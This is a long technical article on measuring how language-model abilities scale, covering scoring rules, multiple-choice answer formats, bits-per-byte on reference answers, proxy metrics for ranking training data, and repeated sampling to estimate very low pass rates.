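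A proper scoring rule gives accurate probabilities the best expected score, but a model's score may not improve steadily with scale. On a four-option question, a small model that spreads its probability evenly has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A larger model that has become confident in a plausible wrong answer scores worse. If a still larger model learns the right answer, the score worsens and then improves as scale increases.

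### How much of the trend survives

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT contain models of many sizes, up to about 13 billion parameters. Most of the data for the other three came from 7-billion-parameter models saved at different stages of training. For each question, the team calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute within a family. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which equals 1 when every increase in compute comes with a better score.

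The main example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the log-probability of the correct option as the score, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 in every family. Converting to probabilities changed nothing, because it preserves the ranking of the models. Normalising over the options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to only about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across combinations of benchmark, family and summary statistic, the correlations followed this order at least 82% of the time under each of three standard correlation measures.

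The drop in correlation at the normalising step is the most convincing part of this evidence. The further drop for accuracy is partly built into the calculation, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 cannot follow a rising trend closely. If only the largest of eight models gets a question right, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.58, even though accuracy never falls as size increases. Choice-normalised probabilities vary continuously, so this limit doesn't explain why they lose the trend.

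Each correlation is also based on only 6 to 13 points, depending on the family, so the figures for single questions are noisy. A high correlation does not show that small models' scores could have predicted those of large ones. The researchers used the scores of whole families and say they did not test such predictions.

The trend weakens because the probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale, usually rising along with the probability of the correct option. One plausible reason is that a model learns what sort of answer fits a question before it learns which answer is right. Once it has learned that a question about the Earth's core calls for a material, it assigns a higher probability to "iron", but also to "basalt" and "quartz". Wei and colleagues had already seen the probabilities of right and wrong options move together in LaMDA. But the two are only loosely related, and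 at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude from question to question.

Switching from accuracy to the Brier score doesn't solve this problem, because the Brier score is computed from the normalised probabilities. Normalising divides *p*<sub>c</sub> by the total probability of all the options, and *p*<sub>c</sub> can't be recovered from the result. This is compatible with the mirage paper's finding that jumps on LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. A continuous metric removes the sudden change from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes more probable than the most probable wrong one, but the gap between the two can still change unpredictably.

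### Why the wrong options do not average out

Over a test with a thousand questions, some wrong options will gain probability and others will lose it. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of these fluctuations don't cancel, because accuracy and the Brier score are not linear in the probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.04 on every question in a test, and the most probable wrong option averages 0.03. If that wrong option is at 0.03 every time, accuracy is 100%. If it is at 0.01 on half the questions and 0.05 on the other half, the average is the same but accuracy is 50%. Variation can also raise accuracy. If the most probable wrong option averages 0.05, accuracy is zero when it is at 0.05 every time, but 50% when it is at 0.03 on half the questions and 0.07 on the other half. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the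 wrong options' probabilities are distributed across questions, not just their average.

Average accuracy on a benchmark will still change gradually if the distribution changes gradually as models grow. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found this kind of regularity in models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they had trained at Apple with a single recipe. They averaged log-probability, loss and the Brier score over whole benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve from each average to accuracy. All three curves fitted closely, with R² above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), and they concluded that the choice among these scores made little difference.

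The 2024 study analysed individual questions using models from several developers, while Apple's researchers averaged over hundreds or thousands of questions and kept the training data and methods fixed. This consistency in training probably kept the behaviour of the wrong options fairly stable from one model size to the next. The claim that fluctuations do not average out is arithmetically correct, but it does not imply that accuracy on a whole benchmark is unpredictable. The wrong options still make it very hard to predict which particular questions the next model will get right.

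### Attempts to model the wrong options

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested, but did not try, fitting a separate trend to the probability of each wrong option on every question. A forecaster could then predict when the correct option would become the most probable. The researchers thought such trends might exist because the probabilities of right and wrong options rise together, but the large spread in those probabilities left them unsure whether anyone could extrapolate the trends.

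Later work has tested simpler versions of the idea, with mixed results. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from models with at most 1.3 billion. They did this once using the loss on the correct answer alone and once using a loss that also accounts for the wrong answers. The relative errors for the 13-billion-parameter model were as follows.

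| Benchmark | Correct answer only | Wrong answers included |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| HellaSwag | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| ARC Challenge | 17.5% | 19.5% |
| ARC Easy | 11.4% | 6.2% |
| Social IQa | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.8% | 0.2% |

Including the wrong answers improved some predictions and made others much worse, most of all on MMLU. The wrong answers do affect accuracy, but a score that includes them is harder to extrapolate, and on MMLU this difficulty evidently outweighed the benefit. This is a weak test of the original proposal, which was to follow each wrong answer separately, because the loss combines them all into one average for the benchmark.

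Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and use the results to choose the data for a large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice by training models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and checking how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model.

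For most of the small model sizes, the best predictors were the plain probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answer choices. The second is surprising because it gives a model credit for assigning high probability to wrong answers. The researchers suggest that it may reflect exposure to the subject. For example, a model trained on geology texts will assign a higher probability to every rock listed in a geology question. The choice-normalised probability and the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival did no better, and on about half of the ten benchmarks they did worse.

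Once the small models were within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores that penalise wrong answers tended to overtake the plain probabilities, which sometimes became less reliable. This suggests that the best metric depends on how well models can tell the options apart. The wrong options mostly add noise until models begin to distinguish them, after which comparing the options gives information that the probability of the correct answer lacks.

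### Full answers and letters

All of these probabilities depend on how researchers present the options, and two formats are common. In the full-text format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation, such as "basalt", "iron", "magma" or "quartz" after a question about the Earth's core. In the letter format, the prompt also lists the answers beside the letters A to D, and researchers compare the probabilities of the four letters.

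The letter format also requires the model to connect its answer with the right letter, a skill researchers call symbol binding. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt contains the fact that corn is yellow, a question about corn's colour, and "yellow" as option A. The model has to work out that the answer is yellow and then connect "yellow" with "A". A model that cannot do the second step will score at chance level even if it can work out the answers.

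*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, shows OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, learning to answer by letter during training. On MMLU, the model's letter score stayed at chance until it had read about 400 billion tokens, while its full-text score was already informative. The letter score then rose well above the full-text score, which levelled off. Judged by its letter score alone, the model would have seemed to know nothing about MMLU's 57 subjects and then suddenly start learning them.

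The same researchers compared 15 models on ARC Challenge. The eight weakest scored near chance when answering with the letter of an option, but above chance when scored on the full text of the answers. Strong models did better with letters. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with full text. The full-text format doesn't show the model the other options, so the model cannot sensibly judge an answer such as "none of the above".

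The format therefore affects the slope of a scaling curve as well as where it rises above chance. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC Challenge results for two Llama 2 models, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the full-text score from 53.1% to 59.4% and the letter score from 53.7% to 67.6%, a gain more than twice as large. OLMES recommends scoring each model in both formats and keeping the better result. That is fair to each model, but it can create a bend in a scaling curve where one format overtakes the other.

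Capable models sometimes do worse with letters. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models without solved examples and found large differences in both directions.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Letter | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 25% | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 25% | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 60.3% | 78.0% |

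In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, which is close to what it does in training. When answering with letters, the average model scored only nine points above chance. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gaps, but even ten examples often did not close them.

### Adjusting for length

The full-text format also has the problem that longer answers have lower probabilities. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.1, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The longer answer has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 0.026, so the short answer wins even though every token of the longer answer is more likely.

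Gu and colleagues compare four ways of dealing with this. Researchers can use the log-probability as it is, divide it by the number of tokens, or divide it by the number of characters. (Dividing by bytes gives a similar measure, bits per byte.) The remaining method compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:",

$$\ln \frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

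which measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It helps when a correct answer uses unusual words. "Whirlpool bath" is less likely than "bathtub" in almost any text, and the correction removes this disadvantage.

The choice of method changes every score calculated from the log-probabilities. In the example with two answers, the short one has a choice-normalised probability of 0.80 if researchers use the raw probabilities, but 0.20 if they first divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. The Brier score and accuracy also change, although the model's output is the same.

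No method is best on every benchmark. Dividing by characters gave the highest accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and comparing with the bare prompt did so on OpenBookQA. The choice between these methods usually affects accuracy less than switching to letters does. Two published scores for Falcon-7B on ARC Challenge, both without solved examples, were 42.4% with division by characters and 47.5% with the bare-prompt comparison, though other details of the tests may have differed. A five-point difference is small for a strong model, but near chance level it can determine whether a small model appears to have any ability.

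Even the chance level can be uncertain with full-text answers, because a model that knows nothing may still prefer some answers for their length or wording. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance level for each benchmark by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores.

### Learning the format

If the letter format requires a separate skill, the point at which a model starts to score above chance should depend on whether its training taught that skill. Several results support this. Bhagia and colleagues note that models learn to answer with letters only at several billion parameters, so they used full text for their small models. But size and the amount of training don't fully explain when models learn this. The original OLMo-7B was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, five times as many as the newer version needed, yet Gu and colleagues found that it scored better on MMLU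 with full text than with letters.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at retrieving facts in different formats. It could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000, answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and answer a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000. Testing only the negated form would make the model appear to need more than twelve times as many steps to learn to retrieve facts as testing sentence completion would.

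*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones. The two groups did not differ significantly on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which were scored using the full text of the answers. When those two benchmarks were rewritten so that models answered with a letter, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. They seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable about science.

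The researchers then trained every model briefly on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Many of the older models rose from chance level by more than ten points on MMLU, and the gap between old and new models shrank to half a point. Much smaller models now showed ability on MMLU, and accuracy rose more evenly with compute. Such brief training is unlikely to have taught the models 57 academic subjects, so they must already have had much of the knowledge.

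If a model cannot connect answers with letters, its probabilities for A, B, C and D contain almost no information about what it knows, so changing the metric would not reveal that knowledge. Its Brier score will be no better than about 0.75 for the same reason that its accuracy is about 25%. This may be part of why MMLU has served as an example of a jump that continuous metrics do not remove. To detect the knowledge earlier, researchers have to change the question, either by scoring the full text of the answers or by teaching the model the format first.

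## Scoring the probability of a reference answer

Many tasks, such as writing a program or solving a word problem, require a model to produce a long text instead of choosing from a list of options. Small models almost never produce a correct answer to these tasks. Researchers can still test whether models get closer to a solution as they get larger by measuring the probability each model assigns to a reference answer, which is a correct solution written in advance.

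### Bits per byte

The usual unit for this is bits per byte. Each halving of a text's probability adds one bit, so a probability of 1/2 corresponds to one bit and a probability of 1/8 to three. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter, digit or space takes up one.

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{reference answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{number of bytes in the reference answer}}$$

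Suppose the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the reference answer is `return a + b`. It has 12 bytes, including the spaces, and four tokens.

| | return | a | + | b | Total bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 0.67 |
| Larger model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 | 0.42 |

If both models give a minus sign a higher probability than the correct plus sign, they will write a program that subtracts, so they will both fail. But the larger model gives the plus sign twice the probability that the smaller one does, and its bits per byte are lower.

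Dividing the loss by bytes makes models with different tokenisers comparable. Suppose a third model also gives the whole line a probability of 1/32, or five bits, but its tokeniser splits the line into only two tokens. Its average loss is 2.5 bits per token, twice the larger model's 1.25, but both models have a loss of 0.42 bits per byte.

Scoring a reference answer takes one forward pass, which is a single run of the network over a text. The network receives the question and the reference answer together and calculates the probabilities of all the reference's tokens at once. Generating a 500-token solution would take 500 sequential steps, and someone would then have to check it. Scoring the reference also requires no wrong options, unlike calculating the choice-normalised probability.

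Scoring the probability of a reference answer makes progress easy to measure, even on long solutions where exact match would always give a score of 0. If the probability of each token in a 200-token reference rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the negative log-likelihood of the solution falls from 200 bits to about 147.

### Decision accuracy

A finer score is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In the DataDecide experiments, Magnusson and colleagues measured this by decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs that have the same ranking with small models as with 1-billion-parameter models.

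$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs that small and large models put in the same order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. Apart from ties, decision accuracy is Kendall's rank correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Chance affects these comparisons because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can score differently. The standard deviation between such runs reached 2 percentage points for some datasets at 1 billion parameters. The researchers therefore trained with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models, and ranked the datasets by the average score of the three large runs.

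Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right. Those models need roughly 2% of the compute of the large models. Ranking by the probability of the answers instead got more than 80% of the pairs right on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the compute, about what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters.

The gain was largest on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks where a model writes short programs that have to pass tests. The small models' pass rates were too low to rank the datasets better than guessing. The probability they gave to the reference programs predicted about 80% of the pairs correctly, even though the large models were still ranked by pass rate.

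The same change did not help on two maths benchmarks, where decision accuracy stayed near 50%. Accuracy rose above 80% only when the researchers also ranked the large models by the probability of the reference. The small models' results could predict which large model would assign higher probability to the reference solutions, but not which would solve more problems.

Decision accuracy also treats every pair alike, whereas a developer mostly wants to find the best dataset. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) gives an extreme example with the same 25 datasets. A ranking that wrongly puts the worst dataset first but is otherwise correct has only 24 of 300 pairs in the wrong order, so its decision accuracy is 92%. A developer who followed it would lose 7.6 percentage points of average accuracy, the whole gap between the best dataset and the worst. In that analysis, which used accuracy as the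 score, no small model size reached a decision accuracy above 89%.

### Signal and noise

A benchmark can fail to separate two datasets because their scores are too close together or fluctuate too much. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) combines these two factors in a ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models with similar training compute, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), divided by that model's average score.

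$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{(m_{\max} - m_{\min})\,/\,\bar m}{s\,/\,\bar c}$$

Here *m* stands for the final scores of the different models, and *s* and *c̄* are the standard deviation and mean of the scores at one model's last checkpoints. If the final scores range from 30% to 36% with a mean of 33%, and one model's checkpoint scores have a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio is 6.

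This noise comes from training rather than from the number of questions. In one 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints, although the questions never changed. More questions don't always help, either. When the researchers kept only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios, out of 57, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Other researchers had found a high share of faulty questions in many of the subjects with the worst ratios.

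Neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to decision accuracy across benchmarks, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79. Heineman and colleagues then replaced each benchmark's usual metric, such as accuracy or exact match, with bits per byte. In each table cell, the first number is for the usual metric and the second is for bits per byte. Decision accuracy is for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. The last column gives the relative error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's results from those of much smaller models.

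| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46% → 77% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% | 11.9% → 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68% → 95% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74% → 96% | 9.2% → 7.9% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
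| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82% → 83% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 60% → 62% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced the forecast error on 73%. The gains were largest on maths and programming, which small models can hardly do at all. On Jeopardy and SQuAD, exact match already had a high signal-to-noise ratio, so there was little to gain, and bits per byte made the forecasts much worse.

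The maths results seem to contradict the finding that answer probabilities did not help with maths, probably because the targets differed. Heineman and colleagues calculate decision accuracy using the same kind of score for small and large models, so their 90% on competition maths means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues obtained a similar figure when they also used the same kind of score for both. Their programming result is stronger evidence, because there the probabilities predicted which models would write working programs.

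One likely reason for the difference is that 1-billion-parameter models solve so few maths problems that their ranking by accuracy is mostly noise, which no score could predict. That can't be the full explanation, since the signal-to-noise ratio was almost as low on MBPP.

### Choosing the training mix for Olmo 3

Both of these studies came largely from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models together with their training data. Ai2 now uses bits per byte to develop its own models. *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, describes two sets of tests. The first, for experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, measures bits per byte on reference answers. The second uses the usual metrics for larger models, which can do the tasks well enough for those metrics to be informative.

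The developers also used bits per byte to decide how much of the training text should come from each source, such as web pages, scientific papers and code. They trained many models with 30 million parameters, about five for every source, each on a different mix. For each task, they fitted a regression that predicts bits per byte from the proportions in the mix. They then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted bits per byte, averaged across tasks, while limiting how often any source could repeat. They used the result to help choose the training data for a model about a thousand times larger.

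*Olmix* (2026) examined how small the models in such an experiment can be. Rankings of the mixes from models with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with those from 1-billion-parameter models. Both rankings used bits per byte, so the correlation doesn't show that the chosen mix also gives the highest accuracy. Ai2's developers have also used bits per byte to make design decisions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to compare network architectures at sizes from 60 to 370 million parameters.

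### Choosing the reference

Many benchmarks supply only a short final answer, and others supply solutions in an unusual format. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better reference would make small models more informative. They had a frontier model (one of the most capable available) write out its reasoning for each problem and used that text as the reference.

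They compared a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 13 billion at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens. For each way of scoring the small model, they measured how closely a fitted curve predicted the large model's accuracy at the same point. The table gives the average R² over six benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and programming.

| Score of the small model | Average R² |
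|---|---|
| Accuracy, or share of programs that work | 0.304 |
| Token edit distance | 0.375 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.194 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own reference | 0.485 |
| Loss on the frontier model's reasoning | 0.867 |
| The same loss with weighted tokens (rBridge) | 0.874 |

Among the continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer did worse than accuracy, and token edit distance, the main metric in the mirage paper, did only slightly better. Changing the reference answer made by far the largest difference, raising the R² on ARC Challenge from 0.17 to 0.95. It changed little on MATH500 and HumanEval, which already supply full solutions or programs.

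Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to familiarity. A small model that has only been pretrained predicts unusual text poorly, so its loss on an oddly formatted reference reflects the format as well as the problem. The reasoning texts were much closer to the small model's training data, and its loss on them was 75% lower on average than on the benchmarks' own references. The references in an earlier method contained phrases such as "I hope it is correct" and predicted accuracy less well.

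The last row of the table shows the full method, rBridge. It weights the loss on each token by the probability the frontier model gave that token when writing it, so that line breaks and stylistic choices count for less than necessary steps of the calculation. The two models may split the text into different tokens, so the method assigns the frontier model's probabilities to single letters and then averages them within each of the small model's tokens. This weighting raised the average R² only from 0.867 to 0.874, and most of rBridge's benefit came from the choice of reference.

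These R² values come from checkpoints of a single pair of training runs. Accuracy generally rises during training while loss falls, so any smooth score will fit fairly well. Ranking datasets is a harder test. On the DataDecide models, rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% with models below 100 million parameters, and matching that with other scores took at least 100 times as much compute. That comparison covered only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, both multiple-choice tests, because accuracy on harder reasoning benchmarks is too noisy at 1 billion parameters to rank datasets.

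In another test, the researchers fitted the relationship between rBridge scores and accuracy on one dataset, then used it to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a second dataset. The predictions were within 1.5 percentage points of the true accuracy on four benchmarks, but on CommonsenseQA the prediction was 54.3% and the true accuracy was 44.6%.

### Eighty ways to compare a model with an expert

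Loss is one way to summarise how well a model follows a reference solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) calculated ten statistics, including loss, at every token of an expert's solution. Four record whether the expert's token is the model's most probable token, or among its top two, three or five. The other five measure the rank of the expert's token, the inverse of that rank, how spread out the model's probabilities are, how far the expert's token falls behind the most probable one, and the probability of the model's top token when it differs from the expert's.

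Some tokens are more revealing than others. Nearly every model can predict a comma, but a variable name or the next number in a calculation is much harder. The researchers therefore averaged each statistic in eight ways, giving extra weight to rare tokens, for example, or to places where the model is uncertain. If *m*<sub>t</sub> is the statistic at token *t* and *w*<sub>t</sub> its weight, the score for one solution is

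$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Combining ten statistics with eight weightings gives 80 proxy metrics, all of which can be calculated from one forward pass per solution. Calculating them took less than five minutes per evaluation, whereas generating answers to a 100-problem benchmark took about two hours.

The first test ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in competition maths, programming, science and professional knowledge. Three open models supplied the expert solutions, and the researchers kept the incorrect solutions to imitate imperfect experts. They chose or trained each proxy on four benchmarks and 60% of the models, then checked its ranking of all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

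| Score | Average rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Combination of three | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The 0.81 comes from a ranking method that learned from many benchmark results, while the loss on web text and rBridge used none. A stricter comparison would rank the models by their known scores on the four training benchmarks, because models that are good at competition maths also tend to be good at graduate science. The 0.54 for a single proxy is closer to what to expect from one score without a learned combination, though choosing that proxy also required benchmark results.

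Patel and colleagues then used the DataDecide models to rank training data. Their best proxy was the share of the expert's tokens that were among the model's top five choices, with extra weight for common tokens. It reached a decision accuracy above 0.85 with about 1/100,000 of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the proxy to match it. At equal compute, the proxy beat rBridge almost everywhere. It also needs only the expert's text, not its probabilities, so the expert can be a person or a closed model. But Patel and colleagues chose it from 80 proxies after comparing them on these same datasets, which makes its lead look larger than it would be on new datasets.

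No single proxy worked best everywhere. For ranking finished models, the most useful single statistic was how often the model's first choice matched the expert on rare tokens. The proxy that had ranked training data well rewards agreement on common tokens. It has a negative weight in the best combination of three proxies for ranking finished models, which penalises models that agree with the expert mainly on common tokens. A developer with a new kind of decision therefore needs some known results to choose a proxy.

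### Extrapolating through a training run

The last test concerned a single model during training. If a proxy changes in a regular way, developers can estimate its final value early in the run. Patel and colleagues fitted the curve *a* − *b t*<sup>−c</sup>, where *t* is the number of training steps, to checkpoints from the first 350,000 steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They then predicted the proxies at about four times as many steps. The average error was 3% of each proxy's range during training.

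They also tested how well the proxies predict accuracy. For ten multiple-choice benchmarks, they fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. They made the same predictions from the loss on general web text and from training compute alone, for comparison. The errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Proxy | Loss | Compute |
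|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | **0.3** | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| WinoGrande | **1.0** | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | **2.2** | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | **0.4** | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | **0.1** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | **3.4** |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.5 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | **0.1** | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | **0.0** |
| PIQA | 2.9 | **2.5** | 6.8 |
| Average | **2.4** | 5.9 | 5.5 |

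The proxies had less than half the average error of the alternatives, but they had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Their advantage came from avoiding large errors. Their worst error was 6.9 points, while predictions from loss and from compute were each off by more than 10 points on two benchmarks. The proxies did slightly worse on BoolQ, Social IQa and PIQA, but these small differences are weak evidence because each error comes from a single final checkpoint. Their error was more clearly higher on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA.

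The curves convert a proxy's value into accuracy, so forecasting final accuracy in the middle of a run also requires estimating the proxy's final value. The researchers tested that step only up to about four times the training. All the results come from one model, and the accuracy forecasts exclude the difficult reasoning benchmarks. Using a continuous score as an intermediate step to forecast across model sizes raises further problems.

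### When the reference misleads

The pass rate is the total probability of all the correct answers a model might write, and the reference is only one of them. Suppose a small model writes the reference program 4% of the time and other working programs 1% of the time. A larger model tends to use a different method, so it writes the reference 2% of the time and other working programs 58% of the time. The pass rate rises from 5% to 60%, even though the probability of the reference halves.

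This matters less for long solutions. If a model gives the reference's method a probability of 10%, that adds about 3.3 bits to the loss when the solution commits to the method. After that, the method is already in the text and the model can continue with it. The penalty is small if the loss over the whole solution is 150 bits. But most of the score then reflects how well the model predicts the details and wording, not whether it would have produced the method on its own.

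Predicting the steps of a reference solution is also easier than generating a solution. A model that would get the third step wrong is still given the correct third step before it predicts the fourth. The difference in difficulty probably grows with the length of the task, because a model working alone has to continue from its earlier mistakes.

A solution written by another model has its own style, and models trained on similar text will assign it a higher probability whether or not they are better at the task. Half of the 18 models in the ranking belonged to the Qwen3 family or were built on it, and one of the three experts was a Qwen3 model. Averaging over three experts reduces the risk that the scores favour models similar to an expert, but doesn't remove it.

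Bits per byte corrects for the number of tokens, but many of the other statistics do not. If one tokeniser splits "1024" into four digits and another keeps it whole, the first model makes four predictions, each with few plausible choices, while the second makes one harder prediction. The shares of tokens they get right are therefore not quite comparable. Even bits per byte is not comparable between Chinese and English, because a Chinese character usually takes three bytes and an English letter takes one.

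Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model, can greatly change the probabilities. It rewards a model for particular ways of answering, which may lower the probability the model assigns to other correct solutions. Among the 18 finished models, the loss on expert solutions had a correlation of only −0.27 with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. Models with similar losses had very different accuracies. The problem seems to come mainly from comparing models with different post-training. Within a single post-training run, the proxies that Patel and colleagues selected had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. Many closed models can't be scored this way at all, because their developers don't provide the probabilities.

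Leaked test data is a particular danger for this kind of score because the score depends on the exact wording of the reference solutions, which a model can learn if they appear in its training text. If a model would otherwise average 0.60 bits per byte on a benchmark, but has memorised 5% of the solutions and scores 0.05 on those, its average falls to about 0.57. That difference could be enough to make a training dataset with leaked answers look better than one without them. Newly written references, such as the reasoning texts in rBridge, offer some protection because the model cannot have seen their exact wording, although it may have seen the question and the final answer.

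## Measuring success rates too small for an ordinary test

A model that gets 1 answer in 10,000 right will score zero on a 200-question test about 98% of the time. A model that is ten times better will still score zero about 82% of the time, so the two will usually get the same score. The probability each model assigns to a reference answer might distinguish them, but it covers only one of the correct answers a model could write. Researchers can measure the pass rate itself by having the model answer each question many times.

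### What a score of zero rules out

If each of a model's *n* independent answers passes with probability *p*, the chance that none passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest pass rate still reasonably compatible with a score of zero.

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table applies this to a 200-question test.

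| Answers per question | Total answers | Chance of a zero if the pass rate is 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound on the pass rate after a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 82% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 14% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | below 1 in a million | 0.0015% |

A scaling curve that stays flat at zero on a 200-question test shows only that the small models' pass rates are probably below 1.5%. The rates could be rising a hundredfold below that level without the test detecting it.

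Extra questions lower the limit in the same way, as the mirage paper's extra arithmetic problems did for GPT-3. But new questions are harder to produce for most benchmarks than for arithmetic, whereas extra answers need only computing time and automatic marking. The software has to sample tokens at random, because always choosing the most probable token would give the same answer every time. The bound also applies only to the questions on the test. A hundred answers to each of 200 questions give a good estimate of the average pass rate on those questions, but a much weaker estimate for new ones.

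### Sampling until an answer passes

Giving every question the same number of samples is wasteful, because an easy question needs only a handful and a hard one may need thousands. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed PassUntil, which adjusts the number to the question. The model answers a question repeatedly, and a program marks each answer immediately, until *r* answers have passed. If that took *K* answers, the estimated pass rate is *r*/*K*.

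The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 to save computation. Without a limit on *K*, the method could measure any pass rate above zero, which explains the phrase "infinite resolution" in the title. In practice they stopped at 100,000 answers per question (10,000 on HumanEval), so a question with no passes could still have a pass rate of up to about 3 in 100,000 (3 in 10,000 on HumanEval).

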